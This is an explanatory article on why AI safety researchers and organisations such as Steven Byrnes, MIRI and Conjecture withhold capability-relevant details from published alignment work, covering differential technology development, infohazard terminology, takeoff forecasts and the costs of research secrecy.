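# Withholding capability-relevant details when publishing alignment theory

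## Why would a safety researcher withhold part of a theory?

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety omit technical details from their publications when they think those details would help others build advanced AI sooner. They still publish their arguments about what could go wrong with a given kind of system and what might prevent it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, takes this approach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results internal, and the company Conjecture published its own secrecy rules in 2022.

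They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can figure things out and get things done across the range of tasks that people can. METR, which evaluates AI models, has collected several definitions: OpenAI's 2018 charter requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while a 2023 Google DeepMind paper sets out five levels and already puts ChatGPT and Gemini on the lowest. In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes sets a higher bar, under which AGIs could conceive and run large projects, such as building a business, with no human help. Today's algorithms fall short of that, and Byrnes admits to not knowing exactly where the line lies.

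Researchers use "capabilities" to mean both what an AI system can do and the research that increases it. "Alignment" means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and alignment theory is the conceptual or mathematical part of that work. Alignment and capabilities research can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes one large area of safety research as specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does. The design step is hard to tell apart from building AI.

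### Two kinds of insight

Anyone who works out how a learning system acquires its goals also learns something about how learning systems work, which people who only want better performance can use. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method with roots in safety research that later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. But some safety ideas don't help capabilities researchers at all. Nate Soares (2018), in a strategy update for MIRI, compared these possibilities to two pieces of mathematics.

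A new way to calculate can have a real safety property without speeding up the matrix multiplications that modern AI depends on. Interval arithmetic is one example. Computers store most numbers with a small rounding error, and these errors can build up unnoticed over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and every operation returns a new pair of bounds that must contain the right answer. If a quantity lies between 2 and 2.1, for example, its square root lies between 1.414 (rounded down) and 1.450 (rounded up). The user then knows how wrong the result can be, but the computer doesn't reach it any faster.

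The other is probability theory. It is not enough by itself to distinguish a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog, and a programmer can build a network that does so while hardly thinking about probability. Yet researchers arrived at machine learning largely through probability and statistics, and they still think about their algorithms in those terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) had already listed the foundations of probability theory, along with neuroscience and cognitive science, among the fields that AI pioneers might draw on.

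Soares argues that if alignment theory produces ideas like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as it can, so that the people building AI adopt them. If it produces ideas like probability theory, the case for publishing is much less clear. An author cannot tell which kind of idea they have, because the advances an insight makes possible may take five or ten years to appear and usually come from other people. MIRI's own work aims at what it calls deconfusion, research that makes it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense, and the consequences of such basic concepts are the hardest to predict. Soares concludes that authors should be conservative and slow to publish, possibly very slow.

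The comparison shows that harmless-looking theory can matter enormously later on, but not how often that happens, and both examples were picked with the benefit of hindsight. Soares gave no estimate and conceded that machine learning researchers were not using MIRI's best-known theories. If existing methods are already close to AGI, a new foundational idea has little chance to influence how anyone builds it, so publishing the idea is less dangerous. Soares accepted this logic but did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

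### Buying time

Withholding details to delay AGI matters only if a later AGI would be safer. The general argument that it would be is called differential technology development, which means speeding up protective knowledge relative to dangerous knowledge so that the protective knowledge arrives first.

Bostrom (2002) introduced the idea of differential technology development in *Existential Risks*. He argued that if a technology is feasible and lucrative, probably nobody can stop it, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence the pace of development and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. So vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines before the machines. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg argues that little required vaccines to come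 after long-range sea voyages, and that the opposite order would have spared the New World massive pandemics.

AGI fits this scheme less neatly than smallpox does. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early because it could help with other dangers, including nanotechnology. Differential development supports delaying AGI only if AI is itself the worst of the risks and preparation reduces it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues along these lines. It treats the arrival of advanced AI as a "step risk", a danger humanity faces when it goes through a transition, and probably the largest of its kind. An extra year before that step may therefore be worth having even if nobody can slow the other dangerous technologies. The paper also argues that delay helps only up to a point. Alignment research presumably has diminishing returns, so eventually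 another year of it would remove less risk than the year adds through technologies such as nanotechnology, and a delay of centuries would be a mistake.

Withholding a theory gains far less than centuries, and may gain no time at all. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, give two conditions for the approach to be practical: someone must be able to foresee what a technology will do, and someone must be able to change when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. For an alignment theorist, Soares's difficulty applies to the first condition. Anyone can decline to publish, but that meets the second condition only if nobody else supplies the same idea.

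Sandberg thinks that speeding up protective technologies deserves more study than slowing risky ones, partly because attempts at control have a patchy record. An author who withholds a whole theory slows both. An author who publishes the safety argument without the dangerous detail tries to speed up the protective technologies while still slowing the risky ones.

### "Infohazard" and "exfohazard"

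People who withhold research this way usually call the withheld part an infohazard, a term that has caused some confusion. It comes from Bostrom, who defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This definition is broad enough to include both the "spoiler hazard" of learning how a film ends and the "development hazard" of a field of knowledge making dangerous technology possible.

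Bostrom's "Information Hazards" sorts hazards by how the information travels. A data hazard is something specific, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. With an idea hazard, the general idea may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard can arise from facts that are already public, when someone points out which of them matter. Alignment theorists mostly face idea and attention hazards, since they rarely have a blueprint to hide. Bostrom observes that the best response to an information hazard is often no response, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests, so he did not write the paper as an argument for secrecy.

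In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argued for keeping "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear for their own sake, such as a spoiler. Other information is harmful to everyone else if it spreads. Reading the DNA sequence of smallpox does the reader no harm, and a recipe for making nuclear weapons out of household materials might even profit the person who has it. Yudkowsky worried that "infohazard" had acquired mystical overtones from the personal sense, and that these would carry over to a mundane problem of secrecy. After considering "sociohazard" and "outfohazard", Yudkowsky settled on "exfohazard" for the second kind.

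The proposal partly succeeded. LessWrong's *Information Hazards*, an index of posts on the web forum where much of this discussion takes place, lists titles with "exfohazard" in them from 2022 to 2025. But one person replying to Yudkowsky pointed out that people in biodefence still used "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense, and saw no reason to take the word away from them. Two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, Conjecture acknowledged both meanings in its policy but kept "infohazard" for information that accelerates AGI. In debates about publishing alignment theory, the word roughly means information that would bring AGI sooner, or otherwise raise the risk of catastrophe, if it spread.

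### Weighing a single publication

In *Needed: AI infohazard policy* (2020), alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked the field to agree on guidelines for which results to publish and what to do with the rest. Kosoy thought it unreasonable for each person to solve this alone, and noted that organisations that might have internal rules did not share or discuss them. The post offers considerations rather than a policy. It argues that some results are worth publishing even though they bring AGI nearer, because they improve the odds of a good outcome. It also argues that researchers should publish most results while no single group can reach safe AGI by itself, but that the incentive for secrecy grows once one group might be able to. In the comments, Kosoy said that the purpose of secrecy was to keep results from the wider AI research community, more than from the general public.

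A withholding policy would have to weigh the safety progress that publication brings against the preparation time it loses, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Let *p* be the chance that an idea matters to capabilities, *d* the number of months by which it would then bring AGI forward, and *s* the safety progress from publishing it, measured in months of work at the field's present pace. Publishing loses *p* × *d* months of preparation time on average, so the author should publish if that is less than *s*. If *d* is 6 and *s* is 1, the author should publish when *p* is 0.1, because the expected loss is 0.6 months, but not when *p* is 0.3, because the loss rises to 1.8 months. The break-even point is *s*/*d*, here about 0.17, and few people could say whether the chance for their own idea is above or below it.

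A commenter on Kosoy's post reached much the same rule by different reasoning. The commenter treated capabilities and alignment as two quantities racing towards unknown thresholds, and advised publishing only what improves the ratio between them compared with the average of all future research. Someone pointed out in reply that if the average direction of research leads to failure, a result that merely matches the average still does harm, because it uses up time in which luck might have changed the direction. On that view, *s* must exceed *p* × *d* by some margin.

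Another commenter suggested judging the danger of a result by how far it goes towards supplying an ingredient that AGI still lacks, how practical it is, and how surprising it is. An abstract idea that anyone in the field might have had would score low. The commenter also noted that a good list of the missing ingredients would itself be an infohazard.

The number most open to dispute may be *d*, because others may find the idea independently. If another group would do so two months later, publishing now can bring AGI forward by at most two months, however important the idea is. With *d* at 2 and *p* still at 0.3, the expected loss drops from 1.8 months to 0.6, and publishing is again the better choice. The gain *s* also shrinks if the other group would have published the safety argument too, though a group interested only in performance may never look for it. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects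 meant to benefit the long-term future, summarises advice that similarly distinguishes how "potent" a piece of information is from how "counterfactually rare" it is, meaning how many others already have it or soon will.

Researchers find it hard to judge how rare their own ideas are. Sandberg notes that several inventors sometimes arrive at the same invention almost simultaneously because the time is right, while other inventions, known as "sleeping beauties", lie neglected for ages. Commenters on Kosoy's post pointed to the long gap between the first papers on neural networks and backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train them. One commenter reckoned that rediscovery becomes more likely as more people work on a problem. If so, *d* is small for a trick that every large laboratory is looking for, and could be large for an odd idea in an area that few people study. Authors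 also can't simply adopt the habits of computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps the defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns that the same can't be assumed for AI research.

An author can also publish the safety argument and leave out the technical detail. Suppose the argument alone still brings 0.8 months of safety progress, and removing the detail cuts *p* from 0.3 to 0.05. With *d* back at 6, the expected loss is 0.3 months, which leaves a net gain of 0.5 months. Full publication would have meant a net loss of 0.8 months, and silence would have gained nothing. This only works if the safety argument can be separated from the technical detail. The argument has to describe the system it is about, at least in outline, and a reader who knows the field may be able to work out the rest from that.

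## What does Steven Byrnes leave out, and why?

Steven Byrnes publishes at length on how a brain-like AGI might behave and how its makers could give it good motives, but he says as little as he can about how its learning algorithm would work. By "brain-like AGI" he means a future AGI that uses the main learning and decision-making principles of the human brain, whether its makers copy them from neuroscience or reinvent them. Byrnes came from physics and took up neuroscience around 2019 to answer his own questions about AGI safety. He published his 15-part series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. He doesn't want anyone to build such an AGI soon, and compares himself to a person working on earthquake safety, who expects earthquakes but isn't a fan of them.

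### Two questions about the brain

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing nothing and learns within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains drives that the genes specify. For example, these drives make pain bad and eating when hungry good. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of his 2024 work, Byrnes likens them to the reward function in reinforcement learning, a kind of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. The reward function is the code that sets that reward.

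The last post of the series, *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, treats two questions as more or less independent: (A) how does the brain's reinforcement learning algorithm work, and (B) what exactly is its reward function? A scientist who studies A needs only one thing that rats like and one that they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the rat's drives. Byrnes's impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on A and almost none that address B directly. He works on B because anyone who builds a brain-like AGI will have to write a reward function for it, and he expects the wrong one to produce an AGI that doesn't care whether people live or die.

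The same post rates research programmes in stars. Reverse-engineering human social instincts, the part of B behind compassion and morality, gets five out of five. Unravelling the "gory details" of the brain's learning algorithms gets "negative 5 stars", because Byrnes wants people to know whether and how they can use a brain-like AGI safely long before anyone can build one. The same concern lowers his rating for a third programme, checking whether his own neuroscience is right. He says readers should throw out the whole series if it isn't, but he gives the programme only three stars. He takes off one because he is confident of the answer, and another because parts of the work come uncomfortably close to the learning algorithms.

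These ratings apply differential technology development to one person's choice of work. Byrnes argues that there is probably more than one way to build AGI, and that researchers are already choosing among them, mostly by what will get them a job, a profit or a prominent publication. Someone who chooses the same way only brings about the same outcome slightly sooner. To change the outcome, a researcher has to choose work for its consequences. Byrnes also thinks that safety work needs a long head start, because nobody knows how long it will take, and people may need decades to accept even a correct argument that some design is unsafe, as they did with evolution and plate tectonics.

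His division between A and B partly answers the worry that a safety argument can't be separated from the technical detail. In his *My AGI safety research* review for 2025, Byrnes says he is ultimately writing for future researchers who have worked out a brain-like algorithm and have a slot in their source code labelled "reward function". At first they can try something obvious, see what goes wrong, switch the AI off and try again. Once the AI is capable enough, that method fails catastrophically, and he hopes they will then look for a better reward function in the published literature. Those readers will already have the answer to A, so they won't need Byrnes to explain it. The omission does create a problem for his present-day critics, who have to judge whether a reward function would work with an algorithm he won't describe.

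The division isn't complete. Suppose someone feels a rush of pleasure when Jun tells them that Xiu finds them cute. The cortex has learned who Xiu is and stores this in unlabelled patterns, so the genes can't have specified in advance which pattern should trigger the feeling. Any theory of social instincts has to explain how the Steering Subsystem recognises the right pattern, so it has to say something about what the learning algorithm produces. Byrnes also says openly that the brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, and that the "secret sauce" of human intelligence is a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex. Pointing researchers to the cortex could be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, though probably a mild one, because *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety* lists several neuroscientists and AI researchers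 who already hold much the same view of the cortex.

### What he declines to say

Byrnes's plainest refusal came in an online discussion of AI hardware with Jacob Cannell, who writes about the efficiency of the brain. The two agree that the cortex and the structures connected to it form a general-purpose learning system. Cannell argues that this system does nothing fundamentally different from deep learning, which uses simple arithmetic and gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors. Byrnes wrote that he thought Cannell was wrong, "but I don't want to talk about it for infohazard reasons". Cannell replied that the existing toolkit was complete, in the sense that one can build any circuit from it. He granted that there was more to learn from the brain, but said that further discussion of that "should be offline".

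Byrnes gave a more general version of the rule to a reader with a background in computational neuroscience, who had asked which kinds of neural network he would count as brain-like. One example was a neural Turing machine, a network with a separate memory that it can read and write. Byrnes answered that such questions were mostly too low-level to matter for safety. He borrowed the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and the procedure it uses. He thinks safety depends heavily on whether people train the network on correct answers or on rewards, and on how they calculate those rewards, but much less on which architecture does the learning.

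In the same reply, Byrnes gave a different reason for keeping quiet. The details of the cortical algorithm are "the very last thing" he hopes anyone figures out about the brain, because they would help enormously in building AGI but only slightly in making it safe. He promised to talk about them as little as he could, and admitted that he hadn't always done so.

The two reasons support each other. A detail that hardly matters for safety has a small *s* in the break-even rule, so even a modest chance that it is dangerous can justify leaving it out. But Byrnes also leaves out irrelevant details that aren't infohazards. When another reader asked why the series discusses dopamine and not serotonin, he said he didn't want to talk about serotonin because it has many roles in the brain, none of them particularly relevant to alignment.

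Other gaps are harder to classify. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes cuts an estimate by a factor of perhaps 100 and says he is "stating this without justification". In June 2025 he declined to argue for his belief that language models will never become superintelligent, without saying why. He doesn't label either gap an infohazard, and he doesn't mention holding anything back in his yearly reviews for 2024 and 2025. His explicit refusals are few, and a reader who finds an unexplained number can't tell whether he has an argument he is withholding or just a hunch.

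### Why a leak would be costly

Byrnes's June 2025 forecast helps explain his caution. He expects a new kind of AI, brain-like and far more efficient than language models, to go from obscurity to superintelligence with very little warning. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch will take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest language models of 2022. Once the new approach does anything impressive-looking, he expects superintelligence to take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, by contrast, forecasts millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes expects the step to take two years at most, and possibly no time at all if a single training run produces both the first impressive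 results and superintelligence.

He expects the gap to be so short because brain-like AI won't get a head start by imitating human writing, as language models do. It will have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. So he thinks nearly all the difficult research will be over by the time anyone outside the field notices brain-like AI.

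Byrnes has published some of the reasoning behind the hardware figure. He starts from a report in which Joe Carlsmith estimates that between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and that imitating each one takes between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations. Byrnes argues for at most 100 trillion signals and one operation each, which makes 100 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card in early 2023, can perform about 83 trillion.

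He regards even that total as a generous upper limit, because running the brain's algorithm directly should take much less computation than simulating the neurons that run it. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. The unexplained factor of 100 accounts for this difference. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one such gaming PC could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He argues that training needn't take much more, since a person's brain does only about 20 times as much computation in growing to age 20 as it then does in a year of work.

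Readers could correct the parts that Byrnes spelled out, but not the factor of 100, because he gave them no argument to check. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after Gunnar Zarncke reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who is supposed to have memorised at least 9,000 books, but Byrnes kept his headline probabilities. Cannell, who saw a draft, thought that memory requirements would raise the number of graphics cards needed for training to about 1,000, and Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little in response.

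If the forecast is right, a leak could do a lot of damage. Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of people or groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. Governments can watch a few giant data centres, but not every gaming PC. He also thinks it hopeless to regulate researchers who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online. That leaves voluntary restraint, and he doesn't expect much from it. Most work in computational neuroscience and machine learning is on question A, and he told the reader who asked about architectures that he was "in no position to slow that tidal wave".

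If thousands of capable people are looking for the same algorithm, somebody else may soon find whatever Byrnes is keeping back, in which case his silence gains little time. But he points out that they have spent decades and billions of dollars without finding it. A correct hint might therefore save them years. The value of his silence depends on whether his private ideas are both right and unusual, which outsiders can't assess without seeing them.

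### The dilemma of secrecy

Byrnes doesn't present secrecy as a solution. Carlsmith has proposed using AI systems to help make later ones safe, for example by doing alignment research, assessing risks or strengthening society's defences. Byrnes thinks this would mostly fail for brain-like AGI, whether or not its developers kept their method secret. If the method became known, takeoff (the climb from the first impressive results to superintelligence) would become "very much sharper still", leaving no time to use the AI's help. If the developers kept it secret, public risk evaluations, widespread alignment research and most kinds of AI-assisted defence would be impossible.

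Byrnes sees one way secrecy might slow things down. A group that was far ahead and kept its algorithms extremely secret could spend its lead on careful testing. He expects this to smooth takeoff by months at best, and doubts that anyone would do it.

The dilemma is about developers who already have a working method. Byrnes estimates that he is writing 5 to 25 years before superintelligence, and his research on reward functions is an attempt to get alignment work done in public before there is a method to leak. This can succeed only if his outline of the future algorithm is roughly right. If it's wrong, the public research may not fit the AI that people build, and he is withholding some of the details that might have revealed the mismatch early.

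### Objections from his readers

One reader who replied to Byrnes's forecast had spent years in a laboratory that builds detailed models of the cortex. This reader expected that reproducing cortical learning would take a lot of experimentation, and saw no reason for the result to be vastly more efficient than language models. The reader didn't ask why Byrnes expected such efficiency, saying that sharing the reasons would be an infohazard, but asked him to consider privately whether such systems might work badly for a long time before they worked well. Byrnes replied that people have been working out the algorithm for decades. He claims that by the time it can do something useful that language models can't do more cheaply, superintelligence will be very close, and that researchers will have made it run efficiently while it was still a toy. He describes the sequence he expects without explaining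 why he thinks the algorithm is so efficient.

Another reader was too harsh in complaining that the forecast mixes fairly uncontroversial points with controversial claims that rest only on Byrnes's intuition, such as that a small, obscure group will suddenly reach the frontier. Byrnes does offer an argument from biology. A genome of about 25,000 genes has to specify the human brain along with the rest of the body, and that one brain design was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. So a compact and very powerful learning algorithm must exist. The argument doesn't show that someone could get from a toy version to superintelligence in 30 person-years, or that a gaming PC would be enough. Readers depend much more on his judgement for those claims.

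A more basic objection is that there may be no secret to keep. One commenter quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's claim that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several quite different network designs now match the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without substantially beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale rather than from a missing idea. Someone else replied that the designs might all share a limitation of the general approach. Byrnes argues that neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that a correct and complete theory would yield a simulation with all the abilities of a human cortex, but nobody has such a simulation. If Millidge is right, the details Byrnes withholds have almost no chance of speeding anyone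 up, but Byrnes also has no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

A commenter who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures below the cortex, placed the missing ingredient in the brain's subcortical areas instead. The commenter thought that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that language models fall short of people because they have nothing like those areas. Byrnes counts part of the basal ganglia in his Learning Subsystem, but the hypothalamus and brainstem are also subcortical, and they are the areas he studies and writes about in public. If the missing ingredient were there, he would be withholding details about the wrong part of the brain.

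### If language models get there first

Byrnes's forecast assumes that language models will level off before they reach AGI as he defines it. At the end of 2025 he conceded that they hadn't leveled off yet, adding "But any day now, right?" They have kept improving since then. In the 2026 revision of his series, he warned against treating a high score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, as a sign of superintelligence. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on the exam with tools. An exam score doesn't settle whether an AI could build a billion-dollar business unaided, which is the bar Byrnes sets.

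Another of his comparisons has aged worse. Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis to explain how a powerful and perhaps simple idea could go undiscovered for so long. Mathematicians had failed to prove this famous conjecture about prime numbers despite a million-dollar prize, but it was proved with AI in November 2026. Byrnes had also argued that language models run into a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. Such an important new proof is hard to reconcile with that ceiling, at least in mathematics.

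This affects the value of withholding details as well as the forecast. Byrnes expects humans to discover the brain-like algorithm, with language models as a convenience like programming software. If AI can settle a question that mathematicians couldn't answer for more than 150 years, it might also find a learning algorithm that neuroscientists haven't, and then withholding a hint would delay the discovery by much less. Byrnes considered whether language models would find the new approach and said he wasn't sure he cared, because he wants to work on what happens afterwards. That is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but a poor defence of keeping the algorithm's details secret, because secrecy is only useful if it changes when the discovery happens.

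## How did MIRI and Conjecture make withholding a policy?

Byrnes decides alone what to leave out of his posts, but an organisation needs a rule that its staff can follow even when they disagree about what is dangerous. In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

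### What MIRI withheld, and why

The rule accompanied a research programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Its researchers wanted new foundations for optimisation (the search process by which machine learning systems improve) that people could understand and direct more easily than gradient descent. Soares publicly described these aims and named Haskell as a programming language the team often used, but said that MIRI wouldn't distribute the technical details anytime soon.

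MIRI still published some theory. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) highlights Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which model an agent without fixing in advance the boundary between the agent and its environment. It also highlights infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel about how to reason when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses. Kosoy had asked the field for a publication policy that same year. MIRI warned, though, that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

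Soares gave five reasons for the rule, only two of which concerned capabilities. The other three would apply even to harmless research: time was short, outsiders would get little from half-formed ideas, and researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain or justify their intuitions to a wide audience. Soares compared MIRI's output to Michael Faraday's journals, which contained hundreds of pages of observations on electricity and magnetism. Most scientists could ignore these observations until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

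The capabilities reasons started from Soares's worry that nobody can tell in advance where a basic insight will lead. He thought this worry was reasonable but was making MIRI's researchers worse at their jobs. They avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, even ones that were probably safe, and these might include most of the deep ideas they were looking for. The new rule let them think more freely, because they could tell colleagues an idea straight away and ask whether it was dangerous only when somebody wanted to publish it. Soares thought postponing that question helped even when the fear turned out to be silly.

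MIRI's silence about a result is hard to interpret because its motives for not publishing were so mixed. Someone there may have thought the result was dangerous, or nobody may have wanted to spend a month writing it up.

The evidence that secrecy frees people's thinking came from the researchers' own reports. MIRI had set up closed retreats and rooms where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long bureaucratic process, and people, including Soares, reported that their brainstorming went further there. Soares gave no numbers and didn't compare these retreats with similar ones that weren't secret. The retreat format is another possible explanation. In its 2020 update, MIRI wrote that small research retreats in general seemed to produce unusually productive conversations, and it presumed that much of their energy came from being new and short.

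Experience in biosecurity offers a little support. David Manheim recognised the problem from that field in a comment on Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a forum post that linked to the announcement. People in biosecurity avoid discussing some defences in public in case they give an attacker ideas, and Manheim found that separating what one thinks about from what one discusses "imposes a real cost".

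### What MIRI expected to pay

MIRI expected the rule to have substantial drawbacks, which is why it hadn't adopted it years earlier. Recruits would be harder to attract and evaluate, though MIRI planned to work hard to offset some of that. MIRI would also lose chances to speed up other people's research, but this didn't worry Soares much, since he doubted that outsiders were getting a lot from its papers. He thought MIRI would probably face the remaining drawbacks in full: less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere, more difficulty raising money, and the social and logistical burden of keeping secrets.

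MIRI seems to have been able to bear the cost in funding at first. By late December 2020 it had received about $6.4 million that year, more than two thirds of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and it decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. Nobody knows how much it would have raised if its research programme had been open. A large foundation may also be able to ask questions in private that a small donor can't.

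Readers mostly accepted the policy but worried about its effect on the field. Ben Pace found it sensible for research but "a very bad strategy" for outreach. TurnTrout, a commenter about to write a dissertation on related problems, didn't want to duplicate insights MIRI already had. Donald Hobson thought MIRI had forgotten about newcomers. He argued that someone who might join in five years would be reading its existing work now to find out whether they were good at it, and that even rough notes would help them.

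John Maxwell saw some value in duplication. NASA sometimes has three teams write the same software independently, then uses the output that most of the versions produce, because the teams are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Maxwell suggested that several independent AI safety teams might catch each other's errors in the same way. But this requires comparing results, which isn't possible if a team keeps its results to itself.

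### How the research turned out

Soares had predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research significantly. In December 2020 he reported that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They had lost hope partly because progress was too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive. This doesn't support his prediction, but it doesn't refute it either, because the research might have gone even more slowly without the policy.

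Soares wasn't sure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Anyone considering a similar approach would want to know, because someone else should try again if MIRI carried out a sound theory badly, but not if the theory was flawed. The update disclosed only that the project had sought practical foundations for alignable AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, which is far too little for another researcher to work out what went wrong. MIRI's own test for releasing a result was whether it had a specific benefit to safety, and a good account of the failure might pass that test by helping others avoid repeating it.

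Outsiders can probably believe the report of failure, because it was embarrassing to make. They learn much less from it about whether the secrecy was justified, since a failed attempt to make AI controllable could still have produced something useful for capabilities, or nothing worth hiding.

One writer deciding whether MIRI deserved donations had offered unflattering explanations for its silence. Its researchers might have failed to produce anything publishable, might enjoy believing they had exciting secrets, or might be up to no good. A commenter teased another critic of MIRI's secrecy for worrying in successive paragraphs that it had no good research and that it was hiding its best research, though someone who can't see the research can consistently have both worries.

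It is unclear even which project failed. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, later wrote that a "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". Those dates don't fit the programme that began in 2017, which MIRI's leaders had given up on by December 2020. Sabien may have meant its last phase or a different project, and the public descriptions aren't detailed enough to tell which.

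In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor points out that mathematicians in the 15th and 16th centuries could prove they had secret methods, without revealing them, by using them to win contests. She complains that people at MIRI who hinted at secret knowledge never put it to such a test. Doing so would have been hard, since MIRI's progress, as Soares had admitted in 2018, showed mostly in abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

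By 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, because it thought the alignment field, including MIRI, had achieved little compared with what was needed. Because of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some of its staff had also come to believe that AGI might need few or no further algorithmic advances. That possibility weakens the case for keeping new foundations secret, by the reasoning Soares gave in 2018.

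### Secrecy between colleagues

MIRI was already keeping secrets before it announced the policy. Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that it became very secretive once its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. She learned almost nothing about her colleagues' secret projects. She recalls a rule against asking one another what they were working on, since an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were supposed to tell an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, arguing that open discussion of the topic would speed its arrival.

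Soares, the executive in question, remembered it differently. He said the researchers themselves wanted closed projects, then got stuck debating whether the results, the research directions or even the names of the participants were private. He said he told them to come to him if they were having trouble, so they could get back to work. Taylor replied that she specifically remembered hearing the rule from leadership at a meeting and had complained about it. She acknowledged that MIRI might have changed it afterwards and that not everyone remembered it.

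Others who replied disagreed about whether such a rule would be unusual. One thought it "nuts" to keep secrets from the very colleagues who understood the danger. Several others said that military and intelligence organisations routinely tell even trustworthy people only what they need to know, because anyone can slip up. Taylor answered that the rule against asking hid only who had a secret project, which would hardly help anyone build an AI. MIRI could have protected its research just as well by letting people say that they had a secret project, but not what it was. This is a good objection to the rule as Taylor remembers it, but not to keeping the projects themselves secret.

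Taylor counts the secrecy among the causes of her severe mental health crisis in 2017. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attributed the crisis to other influences, in a reply that readers rated more highly than the original post. Taylor disputes his explanation, and their public exchange doesn't settle the question.

Taylor's complaint about accountability doesn't depend on the answer. MIRI asked a great deal of its staff and donors on the grounds that its work might be extraordinarily important. It withheld the information they could have used to judge that claim, saying it was too dangerous to share. According to Taylor, it also withheld what they would have needed to judge the danger.

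### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture published its rules in July 2022, leaving out only the details of its information security. Byrnes, Kosoy and Yudkowsky were among those who commented on drafts. In *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), the company says that it wants others to hold it to account, and that organisations with similar rules will be able to talk to each other more freely. It doesn't repeat Soares's argument that secrecy helps people think. Conjecture regarded 99% of ideas as "brain food", whose whole value lies in sharing them, but thought secrecy was worth its drawbacks.

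The policy covers only information that could advance AGI capabilities, not information that might embarrass the company. It sorts projects, code repositories and, where necessary, individual ideas into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it up |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every project member and the infohazard coordinator agree to make it private |
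| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and another organisation | Every project member agrees to make it public, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open |

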